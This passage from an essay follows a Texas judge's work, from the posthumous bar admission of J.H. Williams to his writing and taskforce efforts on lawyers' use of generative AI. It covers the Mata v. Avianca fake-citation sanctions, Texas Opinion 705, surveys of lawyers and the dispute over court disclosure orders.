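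Other explanations are possible. Browning acknowledges that standards varied between committees, and a stricter second committee might have failed a white applicant too. Williams reportedly told the examiners that he would keep studying until he could pass. He may have said this because he had done badly, or because he thought it wise as a Black applicant facing three white lawyers in 1882. Browning is probably right about the motive, but the evidence is circumstantial. Texas Bar Blog's *Texas Supreme Court posthumously admits J.H. Williams to Texas Bar* (2020) reports the motive as fact.

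For comparison, Browning describes Edward Garrison Draper, a Black graduate of Dartmouth who applied in Maryland in 1857. The judge openly refused him because of his race, but gave him a certificate stating that he would have been qualified in every respect if he had been a free white citizen.

Browning first called on the Dallas Bar Association to acknowledge Williams in 2016, in a newspaper article. He found much more support when he and Wright spoke to the association about the case in August 2020, a few months after the killing of George Floyd. On September 16 Eric Moyé, the judge who now presides over Aldredge's old court, threw out the 1882 refusal and declared Williams admitted. Moyé also appointed three current and past presidents of the association as a new examining committee. Browning stood in for the applicant, and the committee unanimously recommended admission.

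District judges no longer have the power to license lawyers, so Browning and Wright also petitioned the Supreme Court of Texas. It granted the request on October 19, 2020, while Browning was still a justice and two weeks before he lost his election. The one-sentence order, *In re Application for Posthumous Bar Admission of J.H. Williams* (2020), admits Williams to the State Bar without mentioning his race or giving reasons.

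The historical society's journal called Texas the sixth state to do this for a person of color. By Browning's own count, Texas was the fifth state, though Williams was the sixth person, because two of the earlier five were in California. The other three were in Washington, Pennsylvania and New York.

Browning has since worked on more cases. According to the 2021 article, he was representing the Seneca Nation and the living descendants of Ely Parker, whom New York refused to admit to the bar in about 1848 because, as a Native American, he did not count as a citizen. Parker later became a Union general and drafted the terms of surrender at Appomattox. Browning's later articles include one on Parker and Maris Pierce, another Seneca, and one on Arthur Madison's reinstatement.

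Browning concedes that a license is no use to someone who has been dead for a century. He thinks these admissions are valuable mainly because they make the profession acknowledge whom it shut out and consider how few minority lawyers reach its upper ranks today. By that standard, the Texas order did less than it could have. When California's supreme court admitted Hong Yen Chang in 2015, it explained the history of the discrimination against him and called his exclusion a "grievous wrong." Chang's case also prompted Goodwin Liu, a justice of that court, to lead a national study of Asian Americans in the legal profession.

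## How he came to write on generative AI

### Before ChatGPT

Browning was writing about artificial intelligence before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2019 he and Alex Shahrestani published *Ghosts in the Machine*, an article on algorithmic bias in the courts. Much of the debate then concerned software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. If the records such a program uses reflect past discrimination, its scores can repeat that discrimination. In *Robot Lawyers Don’t Have Disciplinary Hearings—Real Lawyers Do* (2024), Browning cited the 2019 article alongside a 2016 Wisconsin case about one of these programs.

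His *Real World Ethics in an Artificial Intelligence World* came out in a Kentucky law review in 2022. He complained that other writers had covered only one or two ethics rules, or had treated them superficially. He therefore went through each of the rules that AI affects, starting with competence, and argued that they could adapt to AI as they had to earlier technology.

He presented a version of the paper in a University of Texas webcast on May 5, 2023. In that version, *Real World Ethics in an Artificial Intelligence World*, Browning (2023) imagines a program that learns to speak from recordings, a quarter of which are of chattering monkeys. The program treats every recording as equally valid, so monkey noises turn up in its sentences. A listener would notice immediately, but people often use such programs to avoid having to listen. Browning worries that the same thing could happen in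 decisions about whom to hire, lend money to or jail.

The analogy explains bias well but explains invented court decisions less well, because a language model can make up a plausible case even if all its training data was accurate. Three weeks after the webcast, *The New York Times* reported that two New York lawyers had filed a brief full of invented decisions.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had injured him on a flight from El Salvador to New York. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, sued the airline, Avianca, in state court, and Avianca moved the case to federal court. Schwartz was not admitted to practice there, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed Schwartz's filings, but did not check their substance. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, Schwartz, who had practiced law for more than 25 years, answered with a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT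 had invented.

Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. The two lawyers could still have withdrawn the brief, but Schwartz instead prepared an affidavit with excerpts from some of the supposed decisions, and LoDuca signed it. The excerpts had convincing docket numbers and panels of judges, but one listed a Fifth Circuit judge on an Eleventh Circuit case, and Castel called some of the legal reasoning "gibberish." Schwartz first said he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then admitted that he had done no other research.

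Castel sanctioned them in June 2023 for filing the cases and for defending them after the warnings. He imposed a single $5,000 fine on the lawyers and their firm together. He also made them notify the judges whose names ChatGPT had used, but declined to compel an apology. Browning overstates the penalty, writing that Castel fined each lawyer $5,000 and ordered them to take training and to write apologies to the judges.

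### The Texas taskforce

The State Bar of Texas set up its Taskforce for Responsible AI in the Law (TRAIL) that summer, with Browning as chair. Its 17 members included federal judge Xavier Rodriguez and state trial judge Roy Ferguson. The Texas courts published the taskforce's 2023–24 report in the same file as Graham's *Summary feature in Adobe* (2024), an email about court rules.

In February 2024 TRAIL held a summit in Austin for about 40 people, including a justice of the state supreme court. They agreed that lawyers could no longer avoid AI entirely, since so much ordinary software contains it. Some thought that refusing to use it might one day be unethical. The group wanted any new rule to apply to all filings, however a lawyer had produced them. It also encouraged judges to issue standing orders that educate lawyers about AI, but advised against orders that require lawyers to disclose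 its use.

Browning asked the State Bar's continuing education committee to consider requiring one hour of technology training a year. Participants at the summit had disagreed about this, because some expected lawyers to learn about the risks quickly without it.

TRAIL also wanted the state's rules committees to review Rule 13 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs what a lawyer vouches for by signing a court filing. The committees would consider whether lawyers and people representing themselves needed clearer instructions to check their filings, and whether judges had adequate remedies. This was reasonable because Rule 13 punishes a groundless filing only if the person who signed it also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. A lawyer who carelessly trusted ChatGPT might escape punishment under the rule, although Texas statutes also require diligence.

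The taskforce's most concrete result was an ethics opinion that Browning requested. He asked the Professional Ethics Committee how the existing rules on competence, confidentiality, supervision, candor and fees applied to AI. The committee invited comments on a draft until January 18, 2025, according to the State Bar of Texas' *Professional Ethics Committee Seeks Public Comments on Proposed Ethics Opinion* (2024). The State Bar's *Ethics and Professional Responsibility* lists the final version as issued in February 2025.

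*Opinion 705*, by the Professional Ethics Committee for the State Bar of Texas, applied the existing rules and proposed no new ones. Lawyers almost certainly do not have to use generative AI, but those who do must understand it reasonably well and check everything it produces. They should not enter a client's confidential information unless they are reasonably satisfied that the tool will protect it, or the client has agreed. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent using the tool and checking its work, but not for the time it saved. The committee was less strict about client consent than the American Bar Association and the Florida Bar, whose opinions it read as favoring informed consent before lawyers use these tools. Texas lawyers need only consider whether the circumstances call for it.

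By then Lisa Angelo, a privacy and technology lawyer, had succeeded Browning as chair. In a post for the State Bar of Texas, she describes an online AI toolkit as the main project of her term. She urged the ethics committee not to adopt broad disclosure duties, which she thought would burden small firms most. Her term ended in June 2025, and the State Bar replaced the taskforce with a permanent Emerging Technology Committee.

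### The 2024 and 2026 surveys

TRAIL also had the State Bar survey Texas lawyers in May 2024. The Bar excluded lawyers who had opted out of its optional emails, then drew a random sample of 20,000, balanced by metropolitan area. Only 651 replied, a little over 3%. Of these, 30% said that they or their firms used AI, including 20% of lawyers practicing alone and 55% of those in firms with more than 60 lawyers.

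The Bar reported a margin of error of four percentage points, which covers chance in sampling but not the possibility that the 97% who did not reply were different. More experienced lawyers were more likely to answer, and they used AI less (26% of those with more than 25 years in practice, compared with 40% of those with two years or less). This would make the overall figure for AI use too low. But lawyers interested in AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it, which would make the figure too high. The Bar did not weight the answers, because it found no significant differences in opinions about AI's risks and regulation, but that does not justify leaving the figure for AI use unweighted.

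About 71% of respondents wanted required training in the ethical use of AI, which supported Browning's general approach, though not his exact proposal of a yearly technology hour. But 56.5% wanted lawyers to disclose AI use in court filings, which the summit had advised against three months earlier.

In its next survey, the State Bar of Texas (2026) found that 62% of lawyers used AI. ChatGPT was still the most popular tool and legal research the most common use. Among lawyers who did not use AI, 59% gave ethical concerns as a reason, up from 49%. The 2024 figure is too weak to show exactly how much use grew, but a doubling is plausible. A national survey of more than 700 lawyers found an even higher share, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026).

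### The dispute over disclosure orders

Browning argues mainly, in the 2024 article *Robot Lawyers*, that lawyers who file invented cases have broken existing duties, such as checking their work and telling the court the truth. His clearest example is Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer two years out of law school, who used ChatGPT to write a motion. On the day of the hearing, Crabill discovered that the citations were "garbage" but did not tell the judge. When the judge questioned them, he blamed an intern. Browning calls this a failure of character rather than technology. Crabill lost his job, and Colorado suspended his license.

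Judges have less need for special rules if existing duties cover the misconduct. Rule 11 of the federal civil rules already makes lawyers responsible for what they sign. Yet many judges responded to *Mata* with standing orders on AI, and Browning objects to how much these vary. One federal judge in Ohio banned AI from filings but exempted Westlaw, LexisNexis and Google. A judge on the Court of International Trade wanted lawyers to identify every passage AI had drafted and to certify that they had not leaked confidential information. Browning asks whether a lawyer would have to disclose using Grammarly. He also thinks disclosure takes time and may discourage lawyers from using good tools. He sums up his position as "More education, not more regulation," and prefers guidance from bar associations.

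Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, issued the first of these orders within weeks of the *Mata* story. Everyone filing in his court had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against printed reports or a traditional legal database. Starr explained that AI tools made things up and could be biased. He added that the people who programmed them, unlike lawyers, had sworn no oath to set aside their prejudices and uphold the law. He allowed parties to argue that a particular tool was reliable enough.

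The point about the oath is weak, because paralegals do not take a lawyer's oath either, and the lawyer who signs their work is responsible for it. Starr's concern about invented material was stronger, because in 2023 many lawyers did not know the risk. Schwartz had thought ChatGPT was a legal research database. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's disbarred former lawyer, gave his own attorney false citations from Google Bard without realizing that it generated text. A certificate educates lawyers by warning them just before they file, when they can still check.

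Browning also concedes that lawyers are only part of the problem. People representing themselves have cited invented cases in their filings too, and they do not attend lawyers' training courses. Ferguson, Browning's colleague on TRAIL, applied his certification order to them as well as to lawyers.

The courts remain divided. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected a certificate like Starr's in June 2024, warning that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct. Starr's own district adopted a disclosure rule that September. A Dallas lawyer may therefore have to disclose AI use to the trial court but not to the Fifth Circuit in the same case.

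Browning's preference for education is in some tension with his diagnosis. A course on language models might have stopped Crabill from filing the motion, but it would not have made him honest about the intern. Schwartz and LoDuca likewise made a mistake out of ignorance and then defended it. Training can help prevent such mistakes, and a lawyer who avoids them has nothing to cover up, but it does much less for a lawyer who knows the risk and still does not check. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 34% of law firm lawyers had received no such training, down from 45% a year earlier.

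### Judges who use AI

A year later, in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, Browning (2025) is more sympathetic to the judges. He again reports the criticism that their orders are solutions in search of a problem, but now attributes it to "some attorneys and scholars" and replies that invented citations are a serious problem. He quotes Castel's list of the harms: opponents and courts waste time, clients may be deprived of arguments based on real cases, and the public becomes more cynical about the law. The change is one of emphasis, since he still describes the orders as a patchwork and does not endorse them.

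Most of the article is about judges' own use of AI. Browning accepts it for research and for organizing large records, and he allows cautious use in drafting if the judge checks the result, but he opposes letting it decide a case. He bases these views on the judicial ethics code, which requires judges to be impartial and to protect public confidence in the courts. He therefore dismisses Elon Musk's prediction that his company's chatbot will deliver compelling verdicts.

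In criticizing Utah's interim rules, Browning recognizes that drafting is hard to separate from deciding. Utah lets judges use AI for draft documents if they review whether it has applied the law properly to the facts. Browning asks whether applying the law to the facts is the same as deciding the case. West Virginia's judicial ethics commission takes a more practical approach, in which the judge decides first and then tells the program which way to write the opinion. This protects the decision from the program's influence, but the judge may lose the chance to discover while drafting that the reasoning doesn't work. A New York City Bar group that Browning cites worried that AI drafts could influence judges in ways they did not intend.

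Browning's main example is Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who asked chatbots what ordinary words mean. In a 2024 insurance case, Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping." In a later criminal case, he asked three chatbots about the phrase "physically restrained," ten times each, and their answers varied slightly but shared a common core. He proposed using such answers alongside dictionaries, and published them so readers could judge for themselves. Browning finds this well-intended and cautious, but he also asks whether such questions fall outside the limits on judges' own internet research, and sees a "glaring need" for rules.

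He had asked for less regulation of lawyers, but he wants more for judges. One difference is that most states already hold lawyers to the duty of technological competence that he has wanted for judges since 2020.

### Alabama and the 2026 talk

The Supreme Court of Alabama has also appointed Browning to its AI commission. The commission is considering whether the state's ethics rules should warn lawyers and parties that they can be sanctioned for citing cases that do not exist. Such a warning would be close to the kind of special rule he thought unnecessary in 2024, though it would also be a form of education. He also sits on the Texas Supreme Court's rules advisory committee and its AI subcommittee. In 2025 he reported that the committee was studying whether the rules of evidence needed changes to deal with AI-generated material.

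In 2026 he spoke at a conference of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, the highest military appeals court, with Ray Brescia, a professor at Albany Law School. Their handout, *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, reprints *Robot Lawyers*, in which Browning had written in 2024 that the AI in Westlaw and LexisNexis carried no risk of fake citations, so there was little reason to disclose it. The handout also includes the American Bar Association's July 2024 opinion, which cites a Stanford study that found leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The study counted false or unsupported answers as well as invented cases, so it weakens his claim without directly refuting it, and it gives lawyers good reason to check those tools too.

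*Robot Lawyers* also quotes an earlier Stanford study in which three general-purpose models, ChatGPT 3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, gave false answers at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's main ruling. Those models are now obsolete. Neither study measured how often today's tools are wrong, and recent court cases show only that invented material still reaches judges.

Browning and Brescia's slides, *Lawyers Behaving Badly in the Age of AI*, count down ten of these cases, the latest from March 13, 2026. Several are evidence against the idea that education will solve the problem. A New York lawyer named Blackburn blamed false citations on a LexisNexis AI tool, but the company told the court that he had never subscribed to it. Other courts had already sanctioned him for the same thing. The judge admonished him publicly because earlier sanctions, warnings and training courses had had no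 "appreciable impact." In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined another lawyer $2,500 and described the misuse of AI as "getting worse – not better," despite the courses and articles about it.

Gordon Rees, the national firm Browning left in 2009, had to pay its opponents' fees in a 2025 bankruptcy case because of fabricated citations. It assured the court that it had revised its AI policies. A federal court reprimanded the firm that December, and it later faced sanctions in California for another brief. A government lawyer in North Carolina was given the chance to correct a filing with invented quotations, but submitted a "finalized" version that still contained some.

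A list of the worst cases cannot measure how well training works, because lawyers who learn to check their citations never appear on it. The number of cases could also rise because more lawyers use AI, even if each one is more careful. But repeat offenders had already received the warnings that education is supposed to provide. Courts have imposed heavier penalties on them, including nearly $86,000 in a Florida case and a one-year suspension from federal practice in another.

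The slides also cover the newer problem of whether a person's conversations with a chatbot are protected from the other side in a case. In *Heppner*, a New York federal judge refused to protect information that a defendant had given to a chatbot on his own initiative and then passed to his lawyer. In *Warner*, a Michigan judge protected the chatbot conversations of a woman who was representing herself, treating the chatbot as a tool she had used to prepare her case. The decisions are partly compatible, because only she was doing a lawyer's work. But the judges disagreed about whether using a chatbot means sharing information with an outsider, which matters to any lawyer who types a client's secrets into one.
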